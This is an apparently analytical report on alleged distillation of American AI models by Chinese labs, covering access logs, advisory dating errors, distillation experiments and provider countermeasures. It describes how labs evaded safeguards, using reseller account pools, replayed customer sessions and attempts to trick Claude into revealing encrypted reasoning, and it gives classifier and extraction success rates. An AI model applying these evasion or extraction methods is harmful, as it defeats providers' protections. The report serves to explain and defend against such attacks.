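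These papers are better evidence of training than anything the American companies have released, because the researchers themselves name the teacher, the student and sometimes the number of examples. The Alibaba paper matters most because employees of one of the accused firms wrote it. But the papers describe modest projects. The Shanghai Jiao Tong collection is about 1% of the million prompts Lambert considers normal for supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-4o was nearly two years old when the Meituan paper appeared. Reuters' description of the papers mentions no false accounts or attempts to get at hidden reasoning.

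OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission for this. A company that sells its own models could therefore break these terms even if it publishes its work openly. It is less clear whether a university experiment would. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but Reuters found none that told companies to distil American models.

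### The Chinese replies

Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* that K3's gains came from original changes to the architecture, Baptista reports. In its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes on his blog thezvi, the company says that new designs and better training recipes give K3 about 2.5 times as much capability as K2 for the same amount of compute. This may well be true, but it doesn't answer the accusation, because a lab can invent its own architecture and still copy some of its training data.

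DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It wrote that V3's pre-training text came from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained answers by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek said it had not included those answers on purpose. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment when the American agencies published their advisory a year later.

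The Chinese government has replied several times. In April 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman called the White House's claims "entirely baseless" (AFP, *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'*, 2026). The commerce ministry gave a longer answer on 27 July, after the accusation about K3 and American threats of sanctions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it in full as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry says that the accusations lack evidence and legal backing, that some Chinese models already lead the world, and that Chinese models follow American ones too closely for distillation to be the explanation. It also says that many American companies have themselves distilled Chinese models. CSET remarks that the ministry denies that Chinese companies distil American models while also arguing that distillation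 is common in both countries.

Chinese officials seem to have been less absolute in private. AsiaOne reports that at meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual property theft. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but promised nothing specific.

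The claim about American companies is partly right. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate data for post-training. Fudan University cites another example, the coding model Composer 2. The American company Anysphere presented it as its own until developers found Kimi's name in the software's responses. Anysphere had started from K2.5's weights and trained them further, using about three-quarters of the total compute for that further training. This isn't distillation, and in both cases Moonshot had published the weights for others to use. The American accusation concerns models whose owners forbid this kind of training, and accounts that hid their users' identities.

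A second Chinese complaint, which some American commentators share, is about the American companies' own use of copyrighted material. Writers who sued Anthropic said it had trained on millions of pirated books, and in September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the companies now complaining of theft face lawsuits from artists, writers and media organisations over their training data. This weakens the companies' moral position but has no bearing on whether the Chinese labs did what Anthropic says they did.

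The accusers also have money at stake. Kimi is cheaper than the leading American models, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that American companies increasingly choose such alternatives. Fudan University argues that OpenAI and Anthropic want the government to protect their return on training runs that cost billions of dollars. Anthropic also has a policy interest, because it supports restrictions on chip exports to China. In the same post that accuses the three labs, it argues that their rapid progress does not show that the restrictions have failed, since much of it depended on capabilities taken from American models. Moonshot has a financial incentive to deny copying, because an original model is worth more than a copy and, after K3's success, the company told investors that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months.

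Anthropic's figures could still be accurate despite these interests, and publishing them was somewhat embarrassing for the company because they show that 16 million exchanges got past its defences. But the interests are a good reason to want an outsider to inspect the logs. SCSP, which accepts the general accusation, warns that nobody has independently verified the counts.

### What the logs can and cannot prove

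The evidence that the labs had access is good. Anthropic used several kinds of record that point to the same labs, and other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which would be hard to explain as the behaviour of thousands of unconnected customers.

The size of the campaigns is less certain. Resellers combine many customers' requests, so Anthropic had to decide which requests came from a lab. SCSP cautions that a reseller's customer isn't necessarily distilling anything. Engineers at a Chinese lab may just want a good programming assistant. The agencies report that MiniMax's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write and refine the company's software. Such use also breaks Anthropic's access rules, and it can produce a huge number of exchanges because a coding agent may send dozens of requests to finish one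 task. Anthropic says that the prompts differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus, but it has not divided the 13 million exchanges into those that produced training data and those that produced working software.

Proof that the labs trained on the answers is harder to find. An American provider can see which answers it sends, but not what happens to them in Beijing or Hangzhou. The best clue is the requests themselves, since few people need Claude to invent the reasoning behind thousands of finished answers except to train a model. Another clue is that the output of some Chinese models identifies them as Claude. In the natolambert post, Lambert attributes this to supervised fine-tuning on reasoning that labs extracted from the API against the provider's intention. That is plausible, since a model that learns to predict Claude's text word by word also learns the phrases that often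 occur in it. But the internet contains many conversations with Claude and ChatGPT, and a model could learn the same phrases from them in pre-training, much as DeepSeek suggests.

The agencies make more specific claims, for example that Moonshot used Fable 5 data to train K3. They may have intelligence that supports these claims, but in public they have named the models and the skills, not the source of the information.

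There is least evidence about how much distillation helped the Chinese labs. The agencies infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. This doesn't follow, because the number of requests measures how hard a lab tried, not how much its model improved. The inference is especially weak for DeepSeek, whose 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have filled only about a sixth of a normal fine-tuning dataset even if every one had become a training example. DeepSeek may have taken far more from OpenAI, but OpenAI has not published a figure. Just Security concludes that outsiders can hardly measure what a given campaign contributed, and that the gain probably varies with the skill being copied and how well the lab uses the data.

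People with inside knowledge also disagree. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The US government has not been entirely consistent either. In its April cable, quoted by Chiacu, the State Department said that distilled models seem comparable on selected benchmarks but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system". By September the security agencies were describing the same practice as a threat to American leadership.

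### Dates that do not fit

Some of the dates in the September advisory are wrong. NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 less than a month later, and nine of the 12 models came out after that:

| Released | American models on the agencies' list |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
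| March to May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, "GPT-4 Nano" (presumably GPT-4.1 nano), Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

DeepSeek cannot have used any of these models to train the original V3 or R1, but it kept both names for later versions, which explain most of the discrepancy. An updated V3 appeared in March 2025, an updated R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Claude 3.7 could have contributed to the updated R1, and every model in the table came out at least two months before V3.2.

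Later versions don't explain the period the agencies give. GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 did not exist in mid-2025, so either the campaign continued until the autumn or the list combines several campaigns. The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among its teachers, but MiniMax's M2 came out in late October 2025, three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro, although MiniMax did release M2.1 in December.

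The list for Moonshot is odd in other ways. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, and GPT-3, which dates from 2020. It also lists one Google image model twice, under its official name (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) and its nickname (Nano Banana). The lists look more like inventories of every model the labs queried than records of which models were used to train which. They are still evidence of access, but we would need separate evidence to show that a given teacher model helped train a given student model.

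This affects the advisory's best-known claim, that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek published that figure with the original V3, when the only models on the list that were available were GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini. The figure was never a full budget in any case, since it covers the compute for V3's final training but not earlier experiments. Mowshowitz says that comparing it with an American lab's whole budget is like comparing one lab's spending on apples with another's spending on food.

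The allegation against Z.ai could be true, but the company would have had little time. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, less than eight weeks later. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, rated GLM-5.2 about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. If Z.ai did collect billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, it may have used many of them for a later model.

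### The dispute over Kimi K3

The disagreement about K3 is also largely about timing. Lambert argues in the natolambert post that Fable 5 came too late to have had much influence as a teacher for K3 or GLM-5.2. Fable 5 cannot have been public before 23 April 2026, because the best American model was then GPT-5.5 Pro, which is weaker. According to Chiacu, the US government had Fable withdrawn about a month before K3's launch. Moonshot therefore had at most about eight weeks to query Fable, and at most 12 weeks to get from its first prompts to the end of K3's reinforcement learning before K3 was announced.

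Pre-training was probably over by then, since Mowshowitz reports that K3's training text stops in early 2026. Fable could then have influenced only the later stages of training, but distillation usually happens in those stages, and a lab can add new examples to a fine-tuning dataset quite late. MiniMax began collecting from a new Claude model within a day. Moonshot also had a pipeline for this work, if Kratsios's description of its internal platform is right.

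Mowshowitz disagrees with Lambert about the teacher. He thinks distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, clearly contributed to K3 but is nowhere near the full explanation for it. He cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that K3's pre-training is about eight months behind Anthropic's, and he judges that its post-training is closer to the frontier. Distillation would produce that pattern, because a teacher's answers help mainly in post-training, but so would skilful RL.

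British and American government testers reported that K3's cybersecurity abilities were well below those of other frontier models, Axios notes, even though K3 is excellent at some kinds of coding. One commenter saw this as a hint that K3 was distilled from Fable, because Fable refuses many cybersecurity requests and a model trained on its outputs would have few examples to learn from. But the commenter had seen the same weakness in every open-weight model and thought a general shortfall in reasoning was the more likely cause.

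Other observers have added little that would settle whether Moonshot distilled Fable. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that many experts doubt that distillation can account for K3's abilities, but Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable in developing K3, not that distillation explained K3's abilities. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in the same week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT. The Information found three people who confirmed what Kratsios's post said about Moonshot's use of advanced Nvidia chips, but not what it said about distillation.

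Kratsios and Lambert could both be right. Moonshot may have collected answers from Fable and used some of them in K3's last rounds of fine-tuning, with little effect on the model. Moonshot's earlier use of Claude is more likely to have influenced K3. The 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot all took place before 23 February, nearly five months before K3's launch. In the later phase of that campaign, Moonshot was already trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

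## How much a lab gains from distillation

Experiments give some idea of how much a student model gains from training on a teacher model's answers, though the gain can't be determined from access logs. Researchers have run these experiments since 2023, mostly on small models and on tests of mathematics or programming. The gains range from almost nothing to a near-tripling of the score. They depend heavily on what the student had already learned and whether its training data included the teacher's reasoning.

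### Imitating ChatGPT

In the first careful test of distillation, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the best fine-tuned models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. On standard tests of factual knowledge and programming, however, fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap between the open models and ChatGPT, and training on more of ChatGPT's answers barely helped.

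The student models had picked up ChatGPT's fluent and confident style, which impressed readers who didn't check the facts. Starting from a larger model improved the scores much more than adding data did. Students trained on ChatGPT's answers to one kind of factual question also came much closer to matching ChatGPT on questions of that kind. The researchers concluded that developers of open models would do better to improve their base models than to imitate someone else's model.

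### DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen models

The next well-known experiment gave a very different result. In January 2025, DeepSeek put together about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's full reasoning, and used them for supervised fine-tuning of several smaller open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. It gave these students no reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists the scores of R1 and four students on two mathematics tests (AIME is much the harder) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

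| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion weights, although it uses only 37 billion per token. The largest student kept about nine-tenths of R1's AIME score with a twentieth of the weights. It lost more on GPQA, probably because science questions require facts and a smaller model can store fewer of them. The smallest student still did most of the easier mathematics but failed at the competition problems. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the teacher's broad set of abilities.

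DeepSeek also applied large-scale RL directly to the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, with no examples from R1. That model reached 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, well below the distilled version. For a mid-sized model, distillation from a very strong model worked better than extensive RL and took far less compute.

Several things had changed since 2023. The best student models in the Berkeley study started from Meta's first LLaMA models, which were trained on about a trillion tokens. Qwen2.5 was trained on up to 18 trillion, including much more mathematics and code. ChatGPT's answers contained little reasoning, while R1's traces ran to thousands of tokens. The training sets were also larger. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, 27 times the largest set in the Berkeley study. DeepSeek also tested its student models on the same skills that its examples taught,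 and imitation had already worked in that situation in 2023.

The amount of data probably mattered least. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's chat version of the 32-billion-weight Qwen model on just 1,000 problems with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. The Qwen model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when they forced it to think for longer. DeepSeek used 800 times as many examples and got roughly twice the gain. A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so the student must have learned most of it in pre-training, and fine-tuning must have taught it to apply that mathematics in long, careful steps. If so, a lab can't use distillation to make up for poor pre-training, or at least not cheaply.

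### Full traces, summaries and practice

An outside lab that queries Claude or GPT today is in a worse position than DeepSeek was with its own model, because it normally gets only a summary of the reasoning. In Anthropic's test with Claude Opus 4.8, a student model trained on summaries scored 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on full traces scored 80.4%. The student trained on summaries therefore failed about 44% more tasks. These scores alone don't show how much either student gained, because that depends on its starting score. If both had started at 60%, the summaries would have delivered more than half of the improvement that full traces did, but less than a fifth if both had started at 70%.

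OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar test from November 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports the details. The teacher was a model of the GPT-6 Astra class, working on programming and defensive security tasks. Two copies of one student model trained on its work, one with summaries of the reasoning and the other with all of it. Both then went through a small amount of RL. OpenAI tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks before and after that last step:

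| Benchmark | Summaries, before RL | Full traces, before RL | Summaries, after RL | Full traces, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 13.9% | 20.3% | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 1.5% | 13.3% | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Full traces helped in every comparison, but RL helped more. On SEC-bench Pro, the student trained on summaries could solve almost nothing before RL, then gained 29 points. The student trained on full traces finished about eight points ahead of it. RL narrowed the gap between the students on that benchmark but widened it on the other, so the experiment doesn't settle whether RL can make up for training on summaries instead of full traces.

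These scores are for students that could use up to about 520,000 tokens for reasoning. When OpenAI cut the limit to about 16,000, the order on ExploitBench reversed: after RL, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. The student trained on full traces had presumably learned to reason at length and reached the limit before finishing. OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces limits how much ability distillation can transfer, and says it will repeat the test with other students and training methods.

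Both companies compared two kinds of teaching material, but an outside lab also needs to know how it would do without a teacher. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* by training a range of small open models with either distillation or RL on the same mathematics questions. The teacher was in most cases a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, already trained with RL. RL beat distillation for every student but one. On the smallest models, up to 3 billion weights, the researchers also tried distillation followed by RL, which beat either method alone.

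DeepSeek had found the opposite with its 32-billion-weight student, which performed far better with distillation than with RL. The most likely reason is that the teacher, R1, was about twenty times the size of its student and had abilities that the student would have struggled to discover by itself. In the newer experiment, the teacher was a moderately larger model that had learned through the same RL recipe that the students could use. A lab a few months behind the frontier is somewhere between the two cases, and it should gain most in fields where its own model is furthest behind.

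To explain why the combination works best, Javaheri and colleagues use a measure called pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one student always solves 60% of the problems in a set and never solves the rest, so it scores 60% however many attempts it gets. A second student has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, so it scores 50% with one attempt and 99.9% with ten. RL can improve the second student on every problem, but the first has no correct attempts to learn from on the 40% it always fails. In the experiments, distillation produced students more like the second. They were less accurate than the RL students on a single attempt but solved more problems when given many, and further RL then raised their single-attempt accuracy.

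A test straight after fine-tuning can therefore understate what a lab gains, because part of the benefit shows up later. It is uncertain how far this applies to the models that matter for an agreement, since the experiments covered only mathematics and the student models that went through both stages were hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.

### What 400 billion tokens would be worth

Estimates for real campaigns start from the number of exchanges. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Interconnects assumes that each contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives

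16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, had about 20 billion tokens. The two labs together would have collected eight to twenty times as much. Lambert thinks that expanding Olmo's set tenfold would be quite reasonable, and that this much material could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax alone collected about 100 billion tokens, or nearly 8,000 per exchange. On Lambert's assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, a little less than Epoch AI's figure for distilling R1. Lambert expects that these exchanges had a negligible effect.

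The totals for Moonshot and MiniMax could easily overstate the useful material, because much of the traffic concerned multi-step coding, and a coding agent typically resends the whole conversation with every request. If a task takes 50 exchanges, the early messages may be counted 50 times. If Claude wrote only 1,000 new tokens per exchange, the new text would come to about 16 billion tokens, less than Olmo's set.

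Labs also discard much of the text they generate. According to Interconnects, most distillation uses many tokens to clean up and refine existing data, so a lot of computation yields little good training text. When a lab asks a model to grade data, it gets back a number and perhaps a paragraph of explanation.

Even if we knew exactly how many tokens went into training, we wouldn't know how much they helped. The 1,000 examples in *s1* produced a large gain because the student already had the knowledge and learned from them how to use it better. A billion tokens on skills that a model has already mastered would improve it very little. Lambert calls working out how to use a teacher's text "fundamentally a research problem".

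The counts may also be too low. They cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service up to February, and leave out the larger campaign it later attributed to Alibaba. Lambert says they are only a small part of the synthetic data that developers generate through American companies' APIs. We can conclude that Moonshot and MiniMax had access to enough material to make a real difference to fine-tuning, but the size of that difference is very uncertain.

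### The core of Chinese AI, or a head start

The American security agencies make the strongest claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. Anthropic's February post makes the more moderate claim that the labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) added that such campaigns let companies mimic frontier capabilities for a fraction of the usual time and cost.

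Epoch AI has tried to express the gain as a compute multiplier, the factor by which distillation cuts the compute needed for a given capability. The results with R1 and Qwen suggest a several-fold reduction on GPQA and at least a hundredfold reduction on MATH. This large gap is a reason to distrust both figures, because a multiplier based on one test partly measures how closely the training examples match that test.

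Epoch AI therefore also looks at models that do well on many tests at once. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it could account for at most a sixfold saving in data. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Even so, voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts. Olmo 3 saved data and the mini models saved weights, and neither saving converts neatly into compute. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can reduce compute several-fold but probably not tenfold, though it calls this conclusion weak.

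A tenfold saving is the relevant benchmark for distillation because Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Not all of the saving that Epoch AI estimates is an advantage over the leading labs, because they also distill their own models, with full access to the weights and reasoning.

Lambert points out that a lab also saves compute when it buys answers through an API, because it is in effect renting the provider's chips. To produce the synthetic data for Olmo 3, his team used millions of GPU hours on a government supercomputer and donated cloud credits. For Chinese labs with more money than they can spend on chips, buying answers is one of the few ways to get more compute, and Lambert thinks it is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. A lab would gain this compute even if the teacher were no better than its own model.

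Still, he doesn't think distillation is crucial to these labs' post-training, and he doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect in months of lag. In the later natolambert post, he describes it as a way to seed reasoning behaviour before the main work begins, and he expects its share of final performance to keep shrinking.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best evidence that a lab can skip the seed of example traces and still get most of the ability. RL alone raised the AIME score of its base model, V3, from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1, which started from a few thousand example traces and had more training afterwards, reached 79.8%. On GPQA, R1-Zero scored slightly higher than R1, at 73.3%.

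This test is imperfect because V3 may have picked up some habits before RL from the OpenAI answers in its web text. V3 was also a very large and capable base model. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model gained much less from the same treatment, so skipping the seed is probably an option mainly for labs that can afford a strong base model and plenty of RL.

Such labs have other sources of training examples. A lab can get its first examples from its own model by rejection sampling, although this wastes some compute. American labs buy much the same material from people, through firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay mathematicians, doctors and other specialists to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of such specialists. Hiring them would be slower and more expensive than querying Claude, but a lab that lost access could do it. It could also distill from an open-weight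 model, which Lambert thinks may be easier anyway.

And a first set of examples often isn't what holds a lab back. Building and running good practice environments for RL is usually harder.

On this evidence, "critical core" is too strong a description of distillation. It looks more like a valuable shortcut, perhaps equivalent to having a few times as much compute across a broad range of skills, and much more in a narrow field where the lab is starting from nothing. This is compatible with Lambert's view, since a student model that performs better at the start of RL needs fewer attempts to reach the same level. Distillation can therefore be a small part of training and still save a lot of compute.

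### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most direct test would fine-tune one of two copies of a large base model on a frontier model's traces, then put both copies through identical RL. If the copy without a teacher eventually caught up, the extra compute it needed would measure the head start that the traces gave the other. If it levelled off well below the other, the agencies would have a much better case. Javaheri and colleagues ran a similar test on models of up to 3 billion weights. Moonshot or Alibaba could do it at full scale but have little reason to publish the result. An American lab could run it on Kimi K3, though K3 may already have been trained on material from Claude, which would make the comparison less clear.

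The providers have started a rougher experiment by making their models harder to distill. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. If Chinese labs depend mainly on distillation, their new models should soon arrive late or improve less, and the effect should show across most skills. If they use it mainly to get started in new fields, they should slow down only a little, chiefly in those fields. The result will be hard to interpret for a while because labs can keep using data they have already collected, and any delay might have another cause, such as a chip shortage.

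Models that American companies keep internal provide further evidence, because outsiders can't distill them. If Chinese models gained an ability while only internal American models had it, their developers must have got it another way, through their own research, recruitment or theft. If Chinese models always caught up a few months after an American release, that would fit the distillation theory. But it would also fit other theories, because rivals learn from a release that the ability is possible and then have a target.

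The pattern of strengths within a model is weaker evidence, because, as with Kimi K3, skilful RL could produce much the same pattern.

### When a student can pass its teacher

A student model that learned perfectly from a teacher's text would make the same mistakes as the teacher, just as often. In practice, a student is slightly worse than its teacher, as the Qwen students were.

Rejection sampling can raise this ceiling. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time. If the lab samples four answers to each problem, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%. A student trained only on the correct answers may well become more reliable than the teacher on such problems. But if the teacher never solves a problem, more sampling gives the lab nothing to keep. Selection moves the student towards the teacher's pass@k, the share of problems the teacher solves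 at least once in k attempts, but not beyond it. The lab also needs a way to recognise correct answers.

A lab can also distill from several teachers, for example mathematics from one and programming from another. The agencies allege that Moonshot queried 18 American models. A student that learned each subject from the best teacher could beat every teacher on average across subjects, though it would still be no better than the best teacher in any single subject.

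Beyond that point, the student has to learn from its own attempts through RL. A student that starts near the teacher's level can surpass the teacher if the lab has the compute and the tasks. In Lambert's example, Claude Sonnet overtook the larger Opus, but Anthropic, unlike an outsider, owned the teacher and could see all of its reasoning.

Distillation rarely takes a lab past the frontier, mainly because the company that owns the teacher model can distill it too, with better access. It can sample the model more cheaply, select the best answers and train a successor on them, often using an internal model that outsiders can't query. By the time the follower has collected its data and finished training, the leader will usually have a newer model. DeepSeek drew a similar conclusion in its R1 paper from its work with the Qwen models, writing that distillation is economical and effective but that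 going beyond the present limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

That argument depends on the leader continuing to improve. If the members of an agreement stopped at a fixed capability level but kept selling access to their models, the follower would have as long as it needed to approach that level. Distillation would get it there with less compute, leaving more for the RL that could take it further. Cutting off access would make the approach slower and more expensive, but a lab that had already reached that level could keep improving without a teacher model.

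## Attempts to stop distillation and their effect so far

Exposing the distillation campaigns in February 2026 did not end them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese labs since then and gives figures for five of them:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
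| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

In two weeks of July, DeepSeek sent about 80 times as many requests as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Some of this growth may come from better detection, but the defences in place before the summer didn't keep the labs out. Anthropic and OpenAI have since rebuilt their defences, and the US government has begun to threaten penalties.

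### Finding the accounts

A provider can try to refuse service to the labs altogether. Anthropic checks account data for signs of a reseller network or a user in an unsupported country, and can then require the customer to prove their identity. In February, Anthropic also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. But a reseller with thousands of accounts can keep operating after losing some. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, so that it can act against all of them at once.

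A single request rarely shows that a lab is distilling a model, because many ordinary customers also ask for things like a data analysis with the reasoning spelled out. Detection software therefore has to compare requests across accounts and look for high volume, repetitive structure and a focus on skills that are useful for training. Very few ordinary customers send tens of thousands of variations on one request, all concerned with the same narrow skill, through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

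Labs have made their traffic look more natural by sending requests that real people wrote. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed Claude's answers off as their own models' work and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Xiaomi saved its users' sessions and later replayed them through Claude. These requests are as varied as any other customer's, so software that looks for repetition will find less of it.

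Some labs avoid the provider's checks entirely by buying transcripts of conversations with its models. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought Claude transcripts from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that had logged their users' conversations. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted its users' conversations for training.

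OpenAI has had similar trouble. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that the company acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that distillation increased considerably over the summer. One campaign that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September began in the first week of July, so the operators may have had most of the summer to collect data.

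### Protecting the reasoning

Some labs will always get in, so providers also limit what those labs can take, especially the reasoning trace. Claude's customers see at most a summary of it, but the model needs its earlier reasoning during a long task. Anthropic therefore sends the full reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted "thinking block", which the software returns with the next request. The customer can't read the block, but the model can, and labs have tried to trick it into repeating the contents.

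Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a change that makes this harder. The API returns an error if a developer sends back a thinking block after changing the instructions, tools or earlier messages that Claude had when it produced the block. Several of the newest models also accept a block only from the account that created it or a linked one, so a lab can't easily move its transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

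On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies only to API accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because that is where Anthropic saw most of the abuse. It applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The check also inconveniences honest developers. Many programs replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary, or change the available tools midway, and their developers may have to rewrite them. Until then, developers can have the API drop the affected blocks, but Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens, which the developer pays for.

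Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier, software that judges whether a request is an attempt to extract reasoning. 许 reports that fewer than 0.1% of honest requests set it off. Because honest requests vastly outnumber attacks, they can still make up a large share of the requests blocked. If 1,000 of every million requests were extraction attempts, and the classifier caught 900 of them and wrongly blocked 0.1% of honest requests, it would block 999 honest requests, slightly more than half of the total blocked. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards this accurate, to make repeated attempts expensive. Honest customers also pay for their blocked requests. Anthropic also sets tighter usage limits for accounts that persist.

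OpenAI has published results from its own tests, which used automated attackers that adapted to the defences. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning produced in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

An average success rate can be misleading, because a lab needs only a few methods that work. One lab that Anthropic observed sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Nearly all failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. At a success rate of 0.2%, 12,000 attempts would produce about 24 successes. Their value to the lab depends on how soon the provider notices and blocks them, which a test of single attempts doesn't measure.

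### What a 90% cut is worth

In October, Anthropic reported a 90 to 99% cut in harvested data, measured by the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack.

By taking these measures, Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers and given up "meaningful revenue", according to 许. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million. Anthropic acknowledges that doing nothing is easiest for a provider, since defences are expensive and distillers pay for their tokens.

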